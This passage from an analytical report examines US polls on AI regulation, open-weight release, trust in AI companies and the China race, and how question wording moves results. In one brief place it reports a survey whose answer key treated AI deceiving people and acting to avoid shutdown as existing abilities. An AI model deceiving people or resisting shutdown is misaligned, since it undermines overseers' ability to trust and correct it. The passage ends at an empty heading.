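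In a further analysis, for each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23 percent, and the odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" fell by about 9 percent. But support for international control may be shallow. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that in another survey by Fathom, support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent when it required the United States to cede control.

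Fewer people want AI development halted than want it regulated. Given four options, 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Since 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, at least 44 percent of respondents distrusted those leaders without wanting development to stop.

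### Does distrust favor open release?

Advocates of very different policies claim that the distrustful public is on their side. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, lists poll results on distrust alongside others that show support for strict rules. The Little Tech Association concludes that people want more competition. Supporters of open models often assume that people who distrust the big companies won't want those companies to control the technology.

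The poll that comes closest to supporting this assumption was about decentralized AI, not the release of model weights. In April 2025 the Harris Poll surveyed 2,036 adults for DCG, a cryptocurrency investor. After reading descriptions of "centralized" and "decentralized" AI, 56 percent of voters preferred the decentralized kind, which DCG describes as AI combined with blockchain, the shared record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. DCG owns tokens in one such network, so it gains when people use that network. A decentralized network can keep its models' weights private, and a company can publish weights without using a blockchain.

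The results also do not show that distrust caused the preference. Inside Telecom's *Americans Support Decentralized AI for More Control, Trust* reports that 46 percent of the sample distrusted large technology firms. If that figure also held for voters, as few as 2 percent of them could have both distrusted the firms and preferred decentralized AI. The preference could have been just as common among people who trusted the firms.

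No published survey appears to compare support for open release between people who trust AI companies and people who do not, so the assumption that distrust increases support for openness is untested. There is reason to doubt it, because in Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who trusted AI companies less also saw more risk in AI (a correlation of −0.39). The people with the most reason to take control from the companies may also be the most afraid of releasing a model that cannot be recalled.

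The survey suggested in the previous section, which would ask the same people about their fears and about open release, could also test this assumption if it included questions about trust. With 1,000 people and Quinnipiac's levels of trust, the margin of error for comparing those who trust the companies' leaders with those who do not would be about 7 points. The questions would have to separate doubts about competence from objections to power. If people who doubted competence opposed open release and people who objected to power supported it, the two effects could cancel out, and distrust would wrongly appear to make no difference if the survey had only one question about trust.

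## Who should have access, and who uses AI already

Who should be able to use AI is a separate question from whom to trust with it, and people may answer it differently for themselves, their fellow citizens, small companies and researchers, and foreign adversaries. Open release gives all of them the same access, so a yes-or-no question about openness allows only one answer for all four.

### Four kinds of access

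| Who gets access | What a hosted service can do | What open release does |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Offers use on the company's terms, which can change | Provides a copy that nobody can take away |
| Fellow citizens | Filters requests and closes abusers' accounts | Serves careful and reckless users alike |
| Small firms and researchers | Admits those the company approves, at its price | Lets them build and test without permission |
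| Foreign adversaries | Can refuse them, though some will get around the refusal | Cannot refuse them |

Saying yes or no to each of the four groups gives 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers. Open release matches only one, yes to all four. A hosted service could in principle match any of them, although Anthropic's failure to identify its foreign customers in June 2026 shows how imprecise the match can be.

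Of the 15 sets that open release doesn't match, 14 would still give AI to somebody. The 47 percent of voters who opposed open-sourcing powerful models in 2023 could therefore include people who wanted nobody to have such models and people who wanted everyone except foreign armies to have them. Support is just as hard to interpret, because some supporters may dislike giving adversaries access but accept it so that researchers can have it too. AIPI's July 2024 question about China and free speech had a similar problem, since respondents had to weigh keeping an advantage over a rival against the freedom of fellow citizens.

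Most people who want AI for their own use can get it without open release. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Forty-four percent used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, both of which run on computers that their developers control. Open release offers ordinary users privacy and a copy that no company can withdraw, but firms and researchers who want to alter a model have more to gain from it.

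### Choosing a product and choosing a rule

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 51 percent of Americans had used AI to research a topic, while 21 percent thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the "contradiction between use and trust" striking. At least

51 + 76 − 100 = 27 percent

had used AI for research while trusting it only some of the time or hardly ever. But people can look something up with a tool they distrust and then check the answer, as many do with strangers' advice online.

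In the same poll, 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. People can use AI and want it restricted without contradicting themselves, because choosing a product and choosing a rule for everyone are different decisions. A driver who favors speed limits usually faces no conflict, because the limits still let people drive. Likewise, safety tests for new models would let most people keep their chatbots.

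The two decisions can also conflict. Suppose a driver commutes at 80 miles an hour because nearly everyone on the road does, but would vote for a limit of 60. The driver might score the four possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers better.

| | Others drive at 80 | Others drive at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The driver goes 80 | 2 | 4 |
| The driver goes 60 | 1 | 3 |

The driver does better at 80 whatever the others do. A driver who slows down alone arrives late, has trucks close behind, and makes the road no safer. An enforced limit slows everyone at once and raises the driver's score from 2 to 3. The same preferences therefore lead the driver to go 80 and to vote for the limit.

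Parents choosing AI tools for their children behave much like this driver. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues measured how much roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom would pay for a three-month AI subscription. Demand rose steeply with the share of other teenagers using AI. An earlier version, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), reports that information about possible harms gave parents a worse opinion of unrestricted AI use and made them more supportive of banning AI in schools, but did not change their demand for the subscription.

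Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* found that more than 70 percent of parents thought AI would help their children in the short run, even though it might harm them later. Among those who supported a ban but let their own children use AI, 20 percent mentioned fear of falling behind. Competition may not explain the other parents' choices, though some may feel that pressure without mentioning it.

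A purchase shows that a product is worth its price to the buyer, given what everyone else is doing. It does not show what the buyer would choose for everyone, although some economists would consider purchases better evidence of people's opinions than polls. Many users also have little choice about using AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that, in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, 44 percent of employed people used AI for work and 31 percent said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI uses it, about seven in ten workplace users are required to do so.

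The same reasoning applies to open models. Someone can consistently think a company should never have published a model's weights and still download them, since refusing would not undo the release. It would be inconsistent to want the model withdrawn from everyone and also want to keep using it.

### What heavy users want

If only people who had never tried AI wanted it regulated, support for regulation should fall sharply as use rises. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its probability sample into non-users, who had not used AI in the past month; light users, who had used it once to a few times; and heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. All figures below except those in the first row come from its summer 2026 wave.

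| | Non-users (21% of adults) | Light users (45%) | Heavy users (34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (spring) | 67% | 70% | 60% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (summer) | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| AI will be good for the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will be good for education | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
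| AI will be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Majorities of all three groups wanted more regulation. Multiplying each group's size by its share shows that about 53 percent of adults had used AI in the past month and also thought the government had done too little. This directly estimates how many people hold the supposedly contradictory combination, whereas headline figures give only a minimum overlap.

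In the summer, heavy users were 8 points less likely than non-users to want more regulation. After allowing for the center's weighting, the margin of error on that gap is about 9 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Heavy users were also the least keen on regulation in the spring, which suggests a small real difference, though most of the same people answered both times. The 20-point gap in optimism about the country is much larger than its margin of error of about 7 points.

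Heavy users expect more good from AI, especially in education, but they expect just as much harm to jobs and privacy as people who never use it. That fits the idea that people use AI for its benefits and want rules because of its harms. The survey cannot show whether using AI makes people optimistic or optimists use it more. But Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30, who use chatbots more than older adults, were also more likely to expect AI to harm society.

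Six in ten of the people in Pew's survey who did not use chatbots cited lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy, so avoiding AI is usually not a protest.

Washington AI Network's June 2026 survey, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, seems to show a sharper divide. The 18 percent of Americans who use AI several times a day trust AI company chief executives more than Congress, by 44 to 34 percent, and two-thirds support a local AI data center. Among Annenberg's heavy users, only 17 percent supported new data centers in their area and 60 percent opposed them.

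The different definitions of heavy use can't explain this gap. Two-thirds of 18 percent is 12 percent of all adults, but heavy users who supported data centers made up only about 6 percent of adults in the Annenberg survey. Differences in wording or samples must account for much of the gap. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the centers, and a quarter chose that answer.

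### Benefits, harms and support for rules

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) suggests why people can both use AI and support rules for it. It reports an online survey of 3,524 American adults from May 2021, before ChatGPT. Respondents rated how much AI would benefit them and society, and said whether they agreed that people should use AI, manage it carefully and have the government regulate it.

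The researchers analyzed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together in which the analyst decides beforehand which attitudes may influence which others. They assumed that values and background shape perceived benefit, and that all three shape support for using AI and for rules on it. People who saw more benefit were substantially more likely to support using AI, but perceived benefit had much less effect on support for management or regulation. Removing its effects from the model only slightly reduced the share of variation explained, from 23.5 to 22.0 percent for support for careful management and from 20.1 to 19.0 percent for support for government regulation.

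Support for using AI and support for regulating it sometimes rose together. City dwellers, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs were more supportive than others of both using AI and managing and regulating it. Older and more conservative respondents were less supportive of both. The study also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate AI course, most of whom worked in technology. On a five-point scale, they scored 1.17 points higher than the public on support for using AI, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation.

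We cannot conclude from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model that perceived benefit causes support for use. They acknowledge that a model with the influences arranged differently could fit the same data equally well. Their survey measured support for society's use of AI, which differs from a person's own use. Most respondents in 2021 had never talked to a modern chatbot.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that, in the spring wave, 83 percent of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative wanted more regulation, compared with 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. This may not contradict the 2021 study, which asked only about benefit, because the Annenberg question measured harm and benefit on one scale. Expected harm may explain the 40-point gap, which would fit the surveys described earlier,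 in which people who saw more risk in AI were keener to restrict it. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, which is further evidence against the idea that only people unfamiliar with AI want it controlled.

Even so, 43 percent of the strongest optimists wanted more regulation, so people clearly don't have to dislike AI to want rules for it.

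### Access for foreign rivals

People who want AI for themselves and their neighbors may still want to keep it from foreign governments. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten American adults think foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The figure comes from a Gallup poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology.

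RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a race the country must win. The questions did not mention any trade-offs, so the survey could not show what people would give up to win.

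Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, while 34 percent said it was somewhat important and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. Leading was extremely or very important to 56 percent of people aged 65 and over but 26 percent of those under 30, and to 54 percent of Republicans but 34 percent of Democrats. Support for leading in AI looks lower in this survey than in RAND's earlier one, but the two used different scales, so they don't prove that enthusiasm for the race has faded.

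RAND noted that Americans had nonetheless shown a strong appetite for Chinese technology. When DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, the app became the most downloaded on both Apple's and Google's stores. The people who installed it may not be the people who fear Chinese AI. The 28 percent of RAND's sample who rated their concern at 5 or less could easily account for every user, since Verasight later found that only about 3 percent of people who knew of any AI tool had used DeepSeek in the past month. Download rankings also measure recent installations rather than continued use.

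Someone worried about who leads the world in AI could consistently use DeepSeek, because one more user hardly affects that. Concern about Chinese surveillance would be a better reason to avoid the app, which sends data to the company, but not to avoid DeepSeek's published weights, which people can run on their own machines.

Foreign access also includes far more people than the Chinese government. In Pew's survey, 51 percent expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7 percent expected AI to narrow it. Open release could not satisfy someone who wanted African universities to have powerful models and the Chinese army to have none.

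### Would people accept losing the lead?

A September 2026 Politico poll found that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Trump voters in particular prioritized keeping the lead.

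People who fear extinction but refuse to slow down may be consistent, depending on what they expect to happen if the United States slows down alone. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if American companies keep racing, and 15 percent if a less careful Chinese company takes the lead. That person would expect slowing down to increase the danger. Another also sees a 10 percent risk from racing but thinks it would fall to 5 percent if America slowed down, perhaps because China would feel less pressure to hurry. Both people belong among the 63 percent, and both are consistent, but they disagree about how China would behave.

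Other polls find more support for caution. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April survey in which most registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

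The three questions asked people to accept slightly different sacrifices. Respondents could choose Fox's careful option without accepting second place, and Change Research asked about rules, which people can favor without wanting companies to slow down. A person might also apply one principle to all three questions, such as accepting delay as long as China does not pull far ahead.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 43 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on "U.S. competition with China" and 5 percent expected a positive one. These results are hard to interpret because some of the 43 percent may have feared that China would win, which is a reason to speed up AI development, while others may have feared that the rivalry would become more dangerous, which is a reason to slow down.

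### Keeping AI from China while publishing it

Most American polls on foreign access cover chips, not models. In an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June 2026, 66 percent supported closer congressional oversight of exports of AI chips and technology to countries of concern, and 60 percent supported making exporters add security checks to their chips (*Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026). Two-thirds ranked keeping powerful AI from adversaries above faster innovation, while 21 percent put faster innovation first.

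A person can consistently support both keeping chips from China and publishing model weights. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop, and running a large model takes many of them, so chip controls could limit what rivals do with published weights. This defence would be imperfect, because any adversary that already had enough chips could still use the weights.

The reasons people oppose chip sales therefore matter for open release. American Compass (2026), a think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, commissioned a YouGov poll in May 2026 of 1,000 people matched to a model of registered voters. After hearing arguments on both sides, 58 percent wanted to ban all sales of AI chips, 33 percent would allow sales of only older ones and 9 percent would allow sales of the best.

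Of those who wanted the full ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous technology, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. Only 17 percent chose the need to stay ahead in a race, and 18 percent chose the fear that China would steal American technology. The danger argument applies directly to publishing a powerful model, but the theft argument hardly does, since anyone can download a published model. On another question, 70 percent agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its military, so helping one can help the other. If they applied the same reasoning to model weights, they would expect a model downloaded by a Chinese startup to reach the military.

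But a quarter of the survey's respondents said that AI is not a race and that everyone benefits from technological progress, a view that fits open release well. Even among the 39 percent of respondents whom American Compass classed as strong China hawks, 55 percent wanted President Trump to seek closer economic cooperation with China, and 24 percent wanted him to take a hard line. The hawks who favored cooperation may want to trade in ordinary goods and ban trade in dangerous ones, but American Compass thought the public was unsure what the alternative to cooperation would be.

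The most powerful American model cannot be both published and kept from the Chinese government. AIPI's figures do not show that anyone wants both. Two-thirds of respondents put keeping AI from adversaries first, and 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful models in 2023. If that support has not changed, the two groups add up to only about 90 percent, so they need not overlap.

Someone could also support open release after a delay, a position similar to that of the 33 percent who would sell China older chips. A developer might keep its best model closed for a year and then publish it, when rivals had probably caught up. That would be stricter than current practice, since the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in July 2026.

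Others may think the United States has little lead left to protect. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans believed China was ahead in developing AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was and 33 percent were not sure. People who believe China already leads have less reason to fear that publishing an American model would help it, and may see the release as a way for American companies to compete. They could still object to Americans relying on Chinese open models, the subject of the 2026 dispute in Washington, because that is a separate concern from China gaining access to American ones.

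## How wording and limited knowledge shape the answers

Fear of different dangers and distrust of AI companies can explain why the public's answers seem to conflict, but only if people understand what pollsters are asking. Someone who first hears of model weights in a survey may make up an answer or take one from the wording of the question. If confusion explains the apparent contradictions, surveys should find that people give opinions on things they know nothing about, that their answers change with the wording, and that those who know more about AI answer differently from those who know less.

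### Opinions about things that do not exist

Pollsters can test whether people invent opinions by asking about something imaginary. When an early American pollster asked about a made-up "Metallic Metals Act," about 60 percent of people had an opinion on it, and most of those favored it. In a more careful test, *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) asked randomly chosen parts of a sample different versions of questions about three fictitious issues, then repeated the experiment. A substantial number of people gave opinions, largely because the phrasing and the interviewers' handling of "don't know" pressured them to answer. Such opinions are the non-attitudes that Converse had inferred from unstable answers.

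Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would give opinions on policies that did not exist. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so, especially if they had just been asked about their interest. Having claimed an interest, they may feel obliged to have an opinion. People who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to give one.

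Polls on AI can create the same pressure. The California Chamber of Commerce's 2024 poll on an AI bill, for example, began by asking people how much they had heard about AI, and 87 percent said "a lot" or "some". Those respondents may then have been reluctant to admit, a few questions later, that they had no view on the bill.

### What Americans know about AI

A 2025 GovAI review found that many surveys assume people are familiar with AI instead of measuring how familiar they are. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) is an exception. It reports on a California Institute of Technology survey from March 2026, in which 2,187 registered voters from YouGov's online panel ticked the companies they had heard of. Recognition was 96 percent each for Amazon and Google, 74 percent for OpenAI, 47 percent for Anthropic and 42 percent for DeepSeek.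 The list also included Moros, a company the researchers had invented, and 1.8 percent ticked it.

The low figure for Moros suggests that few respondents were careless or bluffing. It doesn't show that they would have refused to judge an imaginary policy, because leaving a box blank is easier than telling a pollster that you neither support nor oppose something. Recognising a name also takes very little knowledge. The survey took place just after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so some people may have known the company only from that week's headlines. Even recognition is uncertain for DeepSeek, since Verasight found three months later that 31 percent of adults recognised the name.

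Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested knowledge more directly. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants limits on the most advanced AI. Respondents judged whether AI could already do each of 16 things, such as translate correctly or feel genuine emotions. Twenty-four percent got at least 12 right, 61 percent got 8 to 11, and 15 percent got 7 or fewer.

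| A good reason not to build superhuman AI | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could become impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| It could concentrate power in whoever creates it | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| It could cause human extinction | 79% | 65% | 48% |

High scorers worried more, so ignorance does not explain the public's worry. Low scorers were also less impressed by the benefits. Sixty-eight percent of them considered curing diseases a good reason to build AI as capable as human experts, compared with 91 percent of high scorers. People who know little seem to have weaker views on both the worries and the benefits, which fits the idea that some of them have no real opinion.

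The test itself creates part of the link between knowledge and worry, however. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to avoid being shut down. People who already fear AI are more likely to believe both, so they would score higher even if they knew no more than anyone else. Self-rated knowledge is an even worse measure of what people know. Like low scorers, people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were more open to letting technology companies take part in decisions. Forty-six percent of them supported unrestricted development, as did 39 percent of low scorers.

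These results give little reason to expect that better-informed people would agree about open release. High scorers were more worried than low scorers about both loss of control, which is a reason to restrict release, and concentrated power, which is a reason to allow it. The two gaps are about the same size.

Neither survey measured how many people know what an open-weight model is, because Caltech's researchers asked about company names and Bryson Gillette asked about AI's abilities. A pollster could measure this by asking people to choose the correct definition from several, with a "not sure" option. Asking whether they had *heard* of open-weight models would be less reliable, though also asking about an invented term, such as "ring-weight models", would show how many people claim to recognise anything that sounds technical.

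### Agreeing, guessing and choosing the middle

Some respondents agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, a habit known as acquiescence. AIPI put three statements to likely voters in June 2026, and between 82 and 86 percent agreed with each, while 6 to 8 percent disagreed. Similarly, Gallup found in 2025 that 97 percent of Americans agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. They divided when asked who should write them, with 54 percent choosing the government and 53 percent choosing companies working together. (People could evidently choose more than one answer.)

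Acquiescence probably inflates such figures, but it can't account for all of them. For example, 86 percent agreed and 6 percent disagreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch. If opinion were evenly divided, only 6 of the 86 points could be sincere, and the other 80 would have to come from people who agree with any statement.

Volunteer panels may be more vulnerable to careless agreement. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) cites an online poll of volunteers in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability panel, 3 percent agreed. AIPI's respondents also came from online panels, although it weighted answers partly by whether respondents had passed attention checks.

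Pollsters can also create opinions by leaving out "not sure". Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports a YouGov poll of 1,136 American voters about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required tests of the most powerful AI systems for catastrophic risks. When "not sure" was an option, 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. The next question asked only whether the governor should sign or reject it. Eighty percent chose "sign" and 20 percent "reject", a gain of 2 points for the bill and 8 points against it. The group, which co-sponsored the bill, led with the 80 percent figure in its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

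The effect was larger in a California poll from that July, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Thirty-eight percent were not sure whether their state legislators should vote for the bill. Three questions later, the institute asked the same people whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure". Virtually everyone answered, so more than a third of the sample judged the bill's strictness after saying they weren't sure whether it should pass. Sixty percent called it "just right", but only 47 percent had wanted legislators to vote for it.

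People without a settled view tend to choose a middle answer when they can. Roser compared five surveys of American adults, all with probability samples, and found that more people were negative than positive about AI in every one. In June 2026, 52 percent of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. The negative share was almost the same, but the positive share was nearly four times as large. The questions differ in other ways too, but one likely reason is that many people with mixed or mild feelings lean toward optimism when they have to take a side. If so, the ratio of negative to positive views depends heavily on whether there is a middle answer.

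Fox News warns readers of its polls that question order can also influence results. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, the question about concern and excitement followed 13 others about AI, several of which mentioned bioweapons or cyberattacks. AIPI found that 56 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited, 4 points above Pew's figure later that month. If the earlier questions frightened people, they had only a small effect on this answer. Question order may have more effect on opinions about less familiar subjects.

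### Five polls on the pace of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll | What pollsters asked | Too fast, slow down or stop | About right, or keep the pace | Too slow, or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
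| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the pace or move faster? | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% | 21% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast", not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 27% | 8% |
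| Fox News, 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or about right? | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 37% | 7% |

Quinnipiac and CBS polls taken about a week apart both asked what companies should do, yet their results differ by 22 points. Chance could explain only about 4 points of that. The most obvious difference is that Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave people a reason to slow down and an end point. Thirty percent of its respondents wanted companies to stop, compared with 12 percent of CBS's. Quinnipiac also telephoned randomly generated numbers, while CBS used an online panel, so wording may not account for the whole gap.

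Answers are steadier when the question stays roughly the same. In early May, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026), the same share as in YouGov's October poll, although the October poll sampled only registered voters.

Fox News polls show how much a middle answer matters. When Fox offered only careful or rapid development in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters chose careful. A month later, when people could say the pace was about right, a third did, and 59 percent said it was too fast. Evidently, many people who prefer careful development are satisfied with the current pace.

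A "not sure" option seems to draw people away from the middle answer more than from the worried one. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63 percent said "too quickly", 19 percent "about the right pace" and 16 percent "not sure". In Fox's January poll, about the same share thought AI was moving too fast, but 33 percent thought the pace was about right and only 1 percent didn't know. If the two samples were alike, some people who told Fox the pace was about right had no opinion.

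All five polls in the table found a majority in favor of slower AI development, and hardly anyone wanted it to go faster. Whether there is a majority within a particular group is much less certain. Among Republicans, 59 percent told the Economist's pollsters that AI was advancing too quickly, but only 41 percent told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. A politician could truthfully say either that most Republicans think AI is moving too fast or that most do not want companies to slow down.

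### When the alternative changes

Support for a policy depends on which alternatives a pollster offers. In its June 2026 survey, AIPI gave likely voters a series of forced choices. The options included "guardrails", which meant mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models; a "ban", which would temporarily outlaw building systems more powerful than today's; and "no regulation", under which only a model's users would be responsible for illegal uses. AIPI then offered similar choices about building data centers in the respondent's own community, including a ban on new ones.

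| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| AI: guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails, 78–8 | 14% |
| AI: ban or no regulation | Ban, 63–17 | 19% |
| AI: guardrails or ban | Guardrails, 66–21 | 13% |
| Data centers: allow with guardrails or allow with no AI rules | Guardrails, 73–6 | 20% |
| Data centers: ban or allow with no AI rules | Ban, 57–21 | 22% |
| Data centers: ban or allow with guardrails | Guardrails, 47–38 | 15% |

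The description of the data-center ban was identical both times, but support for it fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative included guardrails. Support fell by 18 to 20 points among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell further, from 63 to 21 percent.

Neither drop is evidence of confusion. A person who prefers guardrails to a ban, and a ban to no rules, will choose the ban when the alternative is no rules and reject it when the alternative is guardrails. The majorities are also consistent, preferring guardrails to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and guardrails to no regulation. They don't form a cycle, as majority preferences can when three equal groups rank the options differently.

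Either result is misleading on its own. A campaign against data centers could report that 57 percent want them banned, and a company that builds them could report that only 38 percent do. The Little Tech Association and NetChoice used similar latitude in wording their questions about antitrust. ABC News also reported in October 2026 that most Americans opposed more data centers, so AIPI's 57 percent isn't merely the product of an advocate's wording. But some of these opponents might accept a data center with rules.

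The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) also chose the terms of the comparison. Its guardrails for data centers included worker retraining as well as safety rules, so they might attract people who care about jobs but not about dangerous AI. They also offer a compromise to anyone who dislikes extremes. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings, and acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the question. But AIPI wrote all eight wordings, and an opponent of regulation would have written different ones.

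None of the choices mentioned open release. Open release would probably poll better against control by a single company than against a closed model under independent inspection. AIPI's July 2024 question made open models sound particularly unattractive by pairing them with weaker security.

### One California bill in several polls

In 2024, supporters and opponents of regulation polled the public on the same proposal, California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and add safeguards against any they found, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but the polls remain an unusually good test of how far wording can move opinion.

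| Who paid, and when | Sample | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, May | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and safeguards, with no objections | 77% | – | – |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | Arguments on both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines for startups and companies leaving | 28% | 46% | 26% |
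| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered US voters | Safety tests and safeguards, with no objections | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments on both sides | 62% | 25% | 13% |

The figures for May come from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), whose published summary leaves out the share opposed. Two co-sponsors of the bill paid for the two polls that described only its purpose, and nearly four in five respondents supported it in each. Support was about 15 points lower when respondents also heard objections.

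The Chamber's result was the opposite. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the full question, which did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm. Respondents read that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. Just before that, they had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

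The American Prospect reported that the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, more than the estimated cost of any known model at the time. Only a very well-funded startup would have fallen under it. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said the question described a "made-up bill". A spokeswoman for the Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill's text.

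The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 4 and 5 August 2024 found that 65 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The Chamber began its own poll less than a week later. If the two samples were alike, at least 37 percent of voters would have supported the bill under AIPI's description but not under the Chamber's. Most of this group probably relied on the pollster's description, since voters who already knew the bill would have had less reason to change their answer.

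The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) then asked a critic to help write the questions. Its director developed the wording with Dean Ball, a skeptic of AI regulation who was at the time a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, respondents read that the bill could centralize power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition and safety research. They also read that future models could help people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Respondents favored the bill 62 to 25. Because each side could object to the other's wording, this is the most trustworthy of the figures, although it still measures a reaction to one paragraph.

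The joint poll addressed open release more directly than most later polls. Fifty-four percent of respondents were more concerned about bad actors using AI, and 31 percent were more concerned about power concentrated in Big Tech and closed-source models. Concern about concentrated power is the main reason to favor openness, and a minority chose it even when the question mentioned it explicitly.

In the July survey, 73 percent supported requiring developers to be able to shut down models in their own possession, and 6 percent opposed it. A developer could publish its weights and still meet that requirement, but it could not guarantee the off switch described in AIPI's question. Few respondents to either survey are likely to have noticed this difference.

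### Where wording can reverse a majority

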